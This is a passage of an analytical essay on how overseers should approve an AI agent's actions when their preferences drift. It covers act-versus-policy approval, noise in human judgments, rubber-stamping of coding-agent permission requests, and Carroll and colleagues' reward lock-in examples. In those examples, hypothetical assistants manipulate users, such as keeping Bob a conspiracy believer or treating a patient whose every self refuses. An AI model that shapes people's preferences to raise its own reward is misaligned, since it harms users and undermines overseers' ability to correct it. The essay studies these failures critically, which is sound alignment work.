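Even if judgments about policies and acts were equally noisy, the two methods would spread the errors differently. Suppose an agent has to prune 100 similar shrubs in autumn or spring. After careful thought, the overseer would choose spring for all of them, but in any single judgment the overseer has a 15 percent chance of choosing autumn, which is close to the rate for the controversial kidney cases.

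The agent will prune an average of 15 shrubs at the wrong time whether she approves each act separately or makes one judgment about all of them. If she approves each act separately and her errors are independent, the actual number will be close to 15. If she makes one judgment, there is an 85 percent chance that the agent will get every shrub right and a 15 percent chance that it will get every one wrong.

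The better method then depends on how the harm adds up. A gardener who can replace 15 shrubs but not 100 should prefer to approve acts one at a time, because that scatters her errors. But if the agent asks her 100 times whether to leave a gate open, and deer will eat everything if it is open once, the chance that she never errs is 0.85¹⁰⁰, or less than one in ten million. If she instead judges a single policy of keeping the gate shut, she has an 85 percent chance of saving the garden.

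She can reduce the risk of approving the wrong policy by judging it five times and going with the majority. At least three of the five judgments would then have to be wrong, which has a probability of:

10 × 0.15³ × 0.85² + 5 × 0.15⁴ × 0.85 + 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.027

The risk falls from 15 percent to about 2.7 percent. Judging every act five times would make the judgment of each act just as reliable, but it would take 500 judgments instead of five.

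Taking the majority of five judgments works only if their errors are independent. If the agent always describes the policy in the same misleading way, a framing effect could make all five wrong. For example, if a misleading description accounts for 10 percentage points of a 15 percent risk of error, and independent errors account for the rest, taking the majority would reduce the risk only to about 10 percent. Changing the description each time would help more than asking again in the same words.

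The calculation also assumes that a policy is no harder to judge than an act. People were less consistent about kidney patients when more of the facts conflicted, and a policy may involve many such conflicts. But the same experiments suggest that many errors occur in close cases, where the overseer only slightly prefers one option, so a wrong choice matters little by her own standards.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

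If an overseer reverses an earlier answer, an agent can calculate how likely it is that she has changed her mind. Suppose the gardener's answers are wrong 15 percent of the time, and the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she has come to prefer flowers. She will say "flowers" 85 percent of the time if she has and 15 percent of the time if she has not, so each "flowers" answer multiplies the odds of a real change by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

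| Times in a row she asks for flowers | Chance that she has changed her mind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 91% |

If the agent dug up the beans the first time the gardener asked for flowers, it would probably be acting on noise. Waiting for four requests would make a mistake unlikely, but if the agent asked once a week, a gardener who really had changed her mind would wait about a month for flowers. The agent would learn less by asking four times in one afternoon, because a single mood could affect all four answers. When a decision is easy to reverse, such as what to water first, the agent might as well follow her latest answer.

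*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes similarly checking the people whose ratings companies use to train language models, by repeating questions, changing the wording and varying the order. It argues that some ratings are non-attitudes, meaning that a person answers without having a view, and that others are constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems important.

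Averaging may not remove either of these. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent ratings had been scattered evenly around everyone else's, dropping them should not have moved the averages that far. But inconsistent raters might also hold different values from the others, so removing them could discard real opinions along with noise.

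Repeating a question measures noise best over short periods, before a person has had much time to change. Even then, answers can vary a good deal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and in 59 percent of those where their first preference had been slight. Answers that differ after several months are harder to interpret, because the person could have thoughtfully changed her mind or never had an opinion.

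Knowing what happened between two answers can help show whether the shift is change or noise. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate conversations with AI systems, then rate them again after later activity suggested they might have acted on the advice. Most revisions of trust were downward, and participants said they made them because they had checked other sources or gone back over their options. They had learned something about the advice, so their later ratings were better informed.

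Life events can also change what people want. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience, each participant rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Several large movements at once are less likely to be noise than a single one. But the comparison does not show how often ratings move that much without a new experience, so the experiences may not have caused all the changes.

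### Training that favours recent judgments

Developers often train a language model by showing people pairs of responses and recording which one they prefer. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of using these records, gives a judgment from years ago as much influence as one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, changed the method to give older judgments less influence. If T is the present and a person made a judgment at time t, its weight is:

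γ^(T − t − 1)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most recent judgment counts in full. With γ at 0.95, the value in several of their experiments, a judgment made 14 steps earlier counts about half as much, and one made 50 steps earlier counts about 8 percent as much.

Son and colleagues tested this on simulated changes of preference. In one experiment, one automatic judge labelled the earlier pairs and another labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and the judges often disagreed, the new method predicted the later judge's preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignored time. When preferences did not change, it did as well as ordinary direct preference optimisation.

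The tests counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the latest preferences, and Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important. Their experiments therefore show that the method finds later preferences, but cannot show that an agent should follow them. If the later judgments had come from a person who was tired or hurried, the same weights would have made the model match her considered view less well.

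Giving old judgments less weight also makes it harder to average out noise. With the same number of judgments at each step and γ at 0.95, even a very long record averages out noise only about as well as 39 equally weighted steps. Son and colleagues' theory recommends a lower γ when preferences drift more, but it assumes that the developer knows a limit on the total drift. A developer who sees inconsistent answers may not know whether preferences have drifted at all.

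Recent judgments also become outdated. Son and colleagues' model stops learning once training ends, and they acknowledge that its future users will therefore get a model fitted to past preferences. An agent following a policy that its overseer approved in advance is similar in that respect.

Some later systems keep learning during use. *PREFER* (2026) describes one that summarises reviews and adjusts to each user's feedback. When a simulated user's interest moved to another topic, the system adapted after a delay, because it received feedback only after each interaction. *COPE* (2026) tested another system by replacing its simulated users with different ones partway through training. The system's scores dropped after the switch, then recovered as it learned the new preferences.

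Later training can reduce the influence of earlier preferences even if nobody gives them less weight. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models to be harmless and then helpful, or the other way round. With one standard dataset, the second stage weakened what the model had learned in the first but did not erase it.

Evidence from real users is harder to interpret, because nobody knows for certain when their preferences changed. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 records of a person's interest in a category over time. In 77 percent, the person kept returning to the category, while in 13 percent the interest faded. The paper recommends giving less weight to interests that fade. But an interest that seems to fade may return, as when a gardener stops reading about beans in November and still wants to grow them in March. A sudden burst of interest may likewise mark either a lasting change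 or a passing need.

Li and colleagues likewise treat the later preference as the right one. They built a test from simulated conversations in which a life event changes what a user wants, and an AI model has to choose the response that suits her current preference. One of the wrong responses suits her earlier preference. The best of the 25 models they tested was right 52.8 percent of the time, and all 25 chose the outdated response more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. For two of the newest models, adding a sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. An overseer who wants an agent to follow a change of mind should therefore tell it directly rather than rely on it to infer the change from events in her life.

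### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents, which write and run computer programs, provide large-scale records of act approval. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action by default, although users could let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent submitted. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most permission requests with an automatic check for individual and team subscriptions.

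The approval rate alone does not show whether people were judging well, because a careful user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

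These errors all favored approval and became more common as the requests accumulated, whereas the errors in the shrub example were independent. Asking the same tired person again would probably not correct these errors. The agent could instead ask less often, and only about acts that matter.

People may reject more plans because they read them more carefully, or because a plan contains more to disagree with. They may also reject a plan to ask for a small change. A plan for a programming task is much narrower than a policy covering every history an agent might encounter. The rejection rate also does not show whether people would judge a plan the same way a week later.

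People supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience with it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every action beforehand and instead step in when something goes wrong, which in effect gives the agent general permission that they can withdraw.

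The people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who disliked it had less reason to continue. Even if each person becomes more willing to let it run, she may have learned that it is reliable or grown tired of answering. Neither would mean that she wanted anything different from the agent. To measure preference drift, researchers would need to put the same request to the same people months apart and ask why any answers had changed.

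## Whether advance approval favours the overseer's earlier values

An agent that has established that its overseer really has changed her mind, and is not just tired or inconsistent, still needs to know whether to act on her old values or her new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. An assistant that treats her first instruction as an approved policy will refuse, while one that goes by what she approves of now will place the order.

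### Which preferences count

Carroll and colleagues model a person whose state of mind at step t, θₜ, can change from one step to the next. It includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she would judge the agent's acts. xₜ consists of the situation at step t, the agent's act and the situation that results. The reward R(xₜ; θ) is the score she would give xₜ if her state of mind were θ.

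Designers usually have an agent maximise the total reward over H steps. If the person's state of mind can change, the designers must also decide which θ to use for the scores. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and the table gives the four closest to forms of approval. The sums run from step 0 to step H − 1, and the agent uses expected values if it is unsure what will happen.

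| Objective | What the agent maximises | Preferences it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θ₀) | The ones she started with |
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θₜ) | The ones she holds at each step, added up over the whole period |
| Myopic reward | R(xₜ; θₜ) at each step t, ignoring all later steps | The ones she holds at that step |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θ_H) | The ones she ends with |

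Suppose the gardener employs an agent from March to August. Through May she scores a month of beans at 10 and a month of flowers at 4, and from June she reverses the scores. The agent foresees the change, cannot affect it, and can switch crops without penalty. If it maximises initial reward, it grows beans for all six months, whereas if it maximises final reward, it grows flowers for all six, including the three in which she wanted beans. Under the other two objectives it grows beans through May and flowers after that. Those two would give different results if an act in one month affected later months, because a myopic agent would ignore the later effects.

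Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to ways of training AI systems, but the objectives can also be matched to ways of giving approval. Under policy approval, the overseer picks the policy with the highest V₀, her rating at time 0. Her later preferences can affect how likely she thinks a course of events is, but never how much she values it. For example, she may expect to pull up plants she has come to dislike. If she values a course of events by adding up scores for its steps, V₀ equals the expected initial reward.

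Act approval is closest to myopic reward. The overseer rates each act by her present preferences, and the agent takes the act with the highest rating without trying to improve the ratings she will give later. The match is exact if R stands for her whole judgment of the act, including her forecast of where it will lead. If R covers only the current step, the myopic agent is too short-sighted, because it would never dig a trench in March for beans in July. A variant in Carroll and colleagues' appendix then fits better. At each step the agent plans H steps ahead, scores the whole plan by her current state of mind, takes the first act and plans again:

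R(xₜ; θₜ) + R(xₜ₊₁; θₜ) + … + R(xₜ₊H₋₁; θₜ)

The approver in this variant is naive, since she approves each plan on the assumption that her later selves will follow it. A sophisticated approver would replace the later steps with those she expects to approve when the time comes. In both cases the agent follows the preferences the approver holds at the time of the act.

An overseer can also wait until the end to approve what the agent did, as in Kanwal and Tran's test. An agent that tries to earn the highest approval at that point is maximising final reward.

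### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues' findings about initial reward therefore apply to any approved policy that does not provide for a change of mind. In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He is a believer at the next step if it shows them, and returns to normal if it leaves him alone. The assistant's acts score as follows under each of his states of mind.

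| Bob's state of mind | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

If Bob starts out normal, an assistant that maximises initial reward leaves him alone, which seems right. If he starts out as a believer, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he then loses his belief by chance and wants to be left alone, the assistant will turn him back into a believer, because it still uses the scores he gave at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A myopic assistant would leave him alone as soon as he lost his belief.

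The researchers focus mainly on how AI systems influence people, but an agent can lock in the gardener's March preferences without affecting her tastes.

Carroll and colleagues warn that relearning Bob's preferences from time to time may not be enough to avoid the problem. If the assistant has kept Bob a believer, he will ask for more of the same when it asks him what he wants. An overseer who renews her policy every year could have a similar problem. If years of home-grown beans have made her a keen cook, she will probably choose beans again. Relearning works better when something outside the agent's control changes her mind, such as a visit to a friend's flower garden.

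We cannot tell from the scores alone whether lock-in is bad. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob. She is tired on the couch and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants nudges, even for times when she is tired. Someone who thinks the assistant should leave Bob alone may well think the trainer should nudge Diana. But any rule based only on the scores and how they change must treat the two cases alike.

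### The writer's curse

An agent that follows a person's initial preferences does not necessarily preserve them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does not pursue this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

An assistant that maximises initial reward encourages the overseer to write poetry and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. By his later scores he loses 10 at every step, so his total falls the longer he lives as a poet. He could foresee all this and still approve the policy, because at the start he cares more about being a poet than about being happy.

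Final reward does no better here, because the best plan under it is to encourage him until the last step and then stop. He apparently regains his old ambition when he stops writing, so he then approves of years that he hated at the time. Under act approval, the ambitious man would probably also approve of starting, but he could tell the assistant to stop once he was miserable.

### Acting only where every self agrees

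Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious alternative. They compare each policy with doing nothing and keep only those that satisfy:

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing; θ) for every state of mind θ that she could come to have

EU(π; θ) is the expected total reward of policy π when every step is scored by θ. A policy that passes the test is called unambiguously desirable. Among these policies, the agent chooses one that it cannot improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another. Unlike a weighted average of selves, this rule doesn't require comparing the strength of one self's preferences with another's.

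In one of the paper's examples, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor chose, Taylor would later be glad of the choice. Taylor now, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that remaining undecided is the worst result. The agent may therefore encourage either career.

The rule also gives a good result for the nobleman who is a leftist at 20 and a rightist at 60. If doing nothing means making no gifts, every other option is worse according to at least one of his two selves, so the agent keeps the money.

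For the gardener, the rule may allow too many policies or too few. If she always scores a month of bare soil at 0, then beans all summer, flowers all summer and a switch in June all pass. None of these is better than another by both her March and her June preferences, so the rule does not determine which to choose. But suppose that in both March and June she scores the crop she does not want at −20 a month instead of 4. Beans all summer would then score 60 by her March preferences and −120 by her June ones, and flowers would score the reverse. Switching in June would score −30 by both. Only bare soil passes, although she never wants it. Likewise, the only policy that passes in Bob's case is to leave him alone.

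### The finding on all eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues show that maximising real-time reward can override a preference that all of a person's selves share. This objective can seem the fairest because it judges each moment by the preferences of the self who lives through it. Suppose a patient now scores doing nothing at 5 and a certain treatment at 0. The treatment would make her score everything 20 points higher at the next step, with doing nothing at 25 and the treatment at 20. Both selves prefer no treatment. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while treating her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An agent maximising real-time reward therefore treats her, because it gains more from the higher scores than it loses by ignoring her preference.

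The other three objectives also have serious weaknesses. One uses the preferences she would have developed without the agent, but it would still have the agent push the reluctant poet into writing. Another maximises real-time reward but forbids the agent to alter how her preferences develop, which permits only inaction in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. The last uses a single set of preferences, and the designers have to decide which set is correct.

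Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk influencing people in undesirable ways or are too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail but do not show how often it would. They also assume that the designers know exactly what each self wants and how the person's preferences will change. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose preferences change.

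### A policy that defers to later values

A supporter of policy approval can reply that lock-in results from a badly written policy. An overseer who wants her later values to rule can include a deferral provision, such as "If I ask for flowers in June, grow flowers." The agent will then maximise initial reward by obeying her later self. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski similarly suggests that an agent might think its own plan is good and still conclude that the human would want it to accept correction on principle. Demski adds that the agent would not be guaranteed to conclude this.

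Whether she will approve such a provision depends on why she expects to change her mind. Suppose she now values X at 10 and Y at 0, and is deciding what the agent should do if she later prefers Y. She might have discovered a mistake, for instance by learning something or by thinking harder about what she already cares about. In that case, suppose that by the standards she holds today, Y is really worth 10 and X is worth 0. Let q be the probability that a reversal would come from discovering such a mistake. By today's standards, if she reverses her preference:

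- Keeping X is worth 10 × (1 − q).
- Deferring to her and switching to Y is worth 10 × q.

She should therefore approve the deferral provision only if q is more than one half. If q is 0.7, deferring is worth 7 and keeping X is worth 3. The chance that she will reverse her preference doesn't affect this decision, because the provision takes effect only if she does.

The threshold changes if one mistake would be worse than the other. Suppose that keeping X when Y is better would leave her 30 units worse off, perhaps because the vegetables would poison her, while switching when X is better would leave her 10 units worse off. She should then defer if 30q is more than 10(1 − q), that is, if q is more than one quarter.

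For a pure change of taste, like the gardener's, q is zero, so by her March standards keeping beans is worth 10 and deferring is worth nothing. She might still defer out of consideration for her later self. If letting that self have her way is worth b to her in March, deferring is worth 10q + b, and with q at zero she will defer only if b is more than 10. Many people would value a later self's wishes that highly, at least about flower beds. But b is also one of her March values, so her later self gets her way only if her earlier self values that enough.

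A deferral provision makes it easy to miss that policy approval favours the overseer's earlier values. A policy with this provision can lead to exactly the same acts as act approval, so nobody watching the agent in June could tell which method she had used. She may also see the provision work many times. Each time she learns something about soil or pests and changes her instructions, the agent obeys, so it seems to be following her latest values. She can see the difference only by imagining that she had held other values in March. If she had cared less about her later self then, she would have left the provision out, and nothing she wanted in June would have changed what the agent did.

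A deferral provision may also protect the overseer's changes of taste only because the agent cannot tell them from learning. Suppose that 60 percent of her reversals would come from learning and 40 percent from changes of taste. Nine in ten of the reversals from learning would be right by her present standards, so q is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the agent could not tell the two kinds apart, she would approve a general deferral provision, which would also protect her changes of taste. She could do better by limiting deference to reversals that came from learning if the agent could identify them.

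| Policy if she reverses her preference | Value by her present standards |
|---|---|
| Never defer | 4.6 |
| Always defer | 5.4 |
| Defer only if she has learned something | 9.4 |

If the overseer has approved in advance a policy of ignoring her new tastes, an agent that gets better at distinguishing what she has learned from changes in her tastes could leave her later self with less influence. Asking her repeatedly and recording her reasons help the agent avoid acting on noise, but they would also help it enforce that policy.

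Any advance arrangement, including a set of weights or an expiry date, gives some advantage to the earlier self who sets its terms, but that alone does not make it unfair.

### The young Russian's promise

Parfit's original story of the Russian nobleman, which Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes at length, gives a reason to side with the earlier self. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years, and he means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to agree, even if he later asks her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of her husband as only "his corrupted later self". She promises, and in time his ideals fade.

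*Parfit and the Russians* explains that Parfit uses the case to show how his account of personal identity affects the idea of a promise. Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. But the wife made her promise to a young socialist, and if that young man no longer exists in the sense that matters, she may feel that nobody can release her. She would be in much the same position as an agent following a policy with no deferral provision.

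Parfit (1973) suggested in *Later selves and moral principles* that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that part of what matters in identity is psychological connectedness, which can be stronger or weaker. He claimed that a criminal who is only weakly connected to the person who committed the crime deserves less punishment, and he made similar claims about commitments.

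But weak connections also count against the young man. If the older Russian is almost another person, he has little obligation to carry out his younger self's plans. The young man has not yet inherited the estates, so he is giving away land that will belong to someone he regards as a stranger. He cannot easily treat the older man's land as his own to give away while dismissing the older man's objections as someone else's.

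Parfit thought it was not irrational for people to care less about parts of their future they are only weakly connected to, so even great imprudence might be rational. He held that people should regard great imprudence as morally wrong rather than irrational, and that this strengthens the case for paternalism. By that standard, an overseer who approved a policy that enriched her for five years and ruined her afterwards would wrong her later self, even if the policy was rational by her own values.

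Readers may also side with the young Russian socialist because they admire his generosity. If a young landowner feared becoming generous and made his wife promise to keep the peasants off his land, fewer people would want her to keep that promise. His case has the same structure, as does Bob and Diana's, so people may support the socialist more because they approve of what he wants than because he wanted it first.

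### Directives for dementia

Doctors and families face a similar conflict when a patient with dementia has left instructions about her treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that such directives work best for patients in conditions such as a persistent vegetative state, who have no new interests that could conflict with their old ones. But a dementia patient who once prized her intellect, and asked doctors not to prolong her life if she lost it, may no longer care about it and may enjoy gardening and music.

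The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a patient who has dementia but seems carefree and always cheerful. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* considers what should happen if she catches pneumonia after having refused life-prolonging treatment in advance. Dworkin argued that ignoring her directive would compromise her autonomy and dignity, and so would be crueller than withholding antibiotics, even though withholding them from someone who is enjoying life may seem cruel.

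Dworkin's argument relies on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that experiential interests, such as a casual golfer's interest in a game, are valuable for the enjoyment they give. Someone who does not care for golf is not making a mistake and is no worse off for it. Critical interests concern things that a person's life goes worse without, and Dworkin thought they were generally more important. Margo's pleasure in her days is an experiential interest, while her earlier wish about how her life should end was a critical one.

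The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser's objection to Dworkin is largely about this distinction. Dresser doubts that most people organise their lives around a coherent set of critical interests, since many adapt as their circumstances change, and thinks doctors should give more weight to what the patient in front of them can still enjoy or suffer. Slides on dementia directives from the National Academies include two further objections. People tend to overestimate how much an illness will reduce their well-being, and a directive can deprive them of the chance to revise their preferences in a new situation.

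If people overestimate how bad an illness will be, they are making a factual mistake that a good policy could allow for. A woman who refused treatment because she expected to be miserable would have reason, by her own standards, to let doctors treat her if she turned out to be happy. A woman who refused because she thought a cheerful life without her intellect was degrading would have no such reason. In the earlier calculation, q may be high for the first woman and zero for the second. Dworkin and Dresser disagree most sharply about patients like the second.

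According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin thought that a patient's earlier wishes take priority only after she has lost the capacity for autonomy, which is a much greater loss than being unable to make one complicated medical decision. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska uses a different test, which is whether the patient still has values, even if she is too confused to act on them. If a patient who once prized her independence now cares about her family instead, Jaworska thinks her present values should guide her treatment, with someone else working out how to put them into practice.

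The gardener who wants flowers in June would pass either test. She can form values and act on them as well as she could in March, so even Dworkin's argument for advance directives gives the agent no reason to overrule her. Her change is also permanent, unlike a bipolar episode. If her liking for beans was an experiential interest, like the golfer's interest in golf, it gives her little reason to grow them once it has gone.

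The Encyclopedia also describes a simpler objection to following past wishes. A decision can affect only the present and the future, so it is unclear why interests a person no longer has should matter. This would apply to the gardener and the young Russian as well as to Margo. But it would also imply that nobody has reason to respect the wishes of the dead, which many people would find hard to accept.

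### A right to an open present

Viganò (2023) argues in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* that a person has duties to her later selves. Her present self can restrict what a later self can do, but only because it comes first. Both selves are agents with their own values, and Viganò thinks that a self's place in time does not affect its moral worth, so each has an equal claim to pursue its values.

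Viganò adapts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, which parents can violate by closing off important options before a child grows up. Feinberg did not extend this right to an adult's future self, because he thought an adult's present autonomy came first. Viganò does extend it, arguing that a future self, like a child, cannot yet defend her interests against someone with great power over them. Viganò calls the extended right a right to an open present, because the later self's life will be present to her when she lives it.

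The right requires the present self to protect what a later self would need to pursue almost any set of values, such as health, education, income and basic freedoms. It does not require keeping every option open. A young athlete may train for a professional career, for example, but should also get enough education to do something else later. By this standard, the gardener may approve a summer of beans with no deferral provision, because she will still be able to pursue other values in June. She may not approve a policy under which the AI spends her pension on a vineyard and ignores all her later objections.

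Viganò also notes that later selves can normally protect themselves by abandoning earlier plans. Viganò thinks a later self is justified in doing so if her core values have changed, and that carrying out plans she no longer shares would be inauthentic. But if an agent carries out the plan and has no deferral provision, the earlier self makes the choice and the later self can no longer refuse to continue.

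Whether binding a later self reduces a person's autonomy depends on who counts as the agent. Pettigrew observes that many philosophers think people lose autonomy when they lose options, especially options they would have chosen. If each self is a separate agent, binding a later self reduces that self's autonomy. If only the whole person counts, she may still be autonomous, because she has directed her own life in a way that she largely endorses. But this reasoning does not fit someone who binds herself at 20 to a cause she abandons at 30, since she may object to the commitment for fifty years.

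### How act approval favours the present self

Act approval also favours one self, the one who is judging when the agent acts. An earlier self has no say over the act unless the present one chooses to respect her wishes. Viganò cites the philosopher Krister Bykvist, who defends a similar view, that a past preference about how things should be now counts only if the person still holds it. That would justify ignoring the gardener's wish for beans in June, but not neglecting future selves.

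Approving acts one at a time also gives the overseer's later selves no say. Carroll and colleagues describe a news service that shows a user whatever he would rate highest at that moment. It shows him clickbait, which he enjoys briefly before he loses faith in all its recommendations. An overseer who approved each item separately could end up in the same position. If a gardener lets her agent cut down a hundred-year-old magnolia in March to make room for beans, she cannot get it back in June by approving a different act.

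When acts can be undone, act approval favours later selves, who can use up what earlier selves have built. Suppose a woman has her agent save £1,000 a year for nine years to build a greenhouse. In the tenth year she loses interest in gardening and tells the agent to spend the £9,000 on a cruise. Under act approval, the agent books the cruise, even though she went without things for nine years to save for the greenhouse. Under a policy approved in the first year, it would have built the greenhouse even though she no longer wanted it.

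If she had foreseen in the first year that she would later want to spend the money on a cruise, she might never have started saving. She would then have spent her £1,000 on something else and had neither a greenhouse nor a cruise in the tenth year. She could avoid this by approving a policy that kept half the money for the greenhouse and let her later self redirect the rest. Her later self might also prefer this policy to inheriting nothing, even though her earlier self had set its terms.
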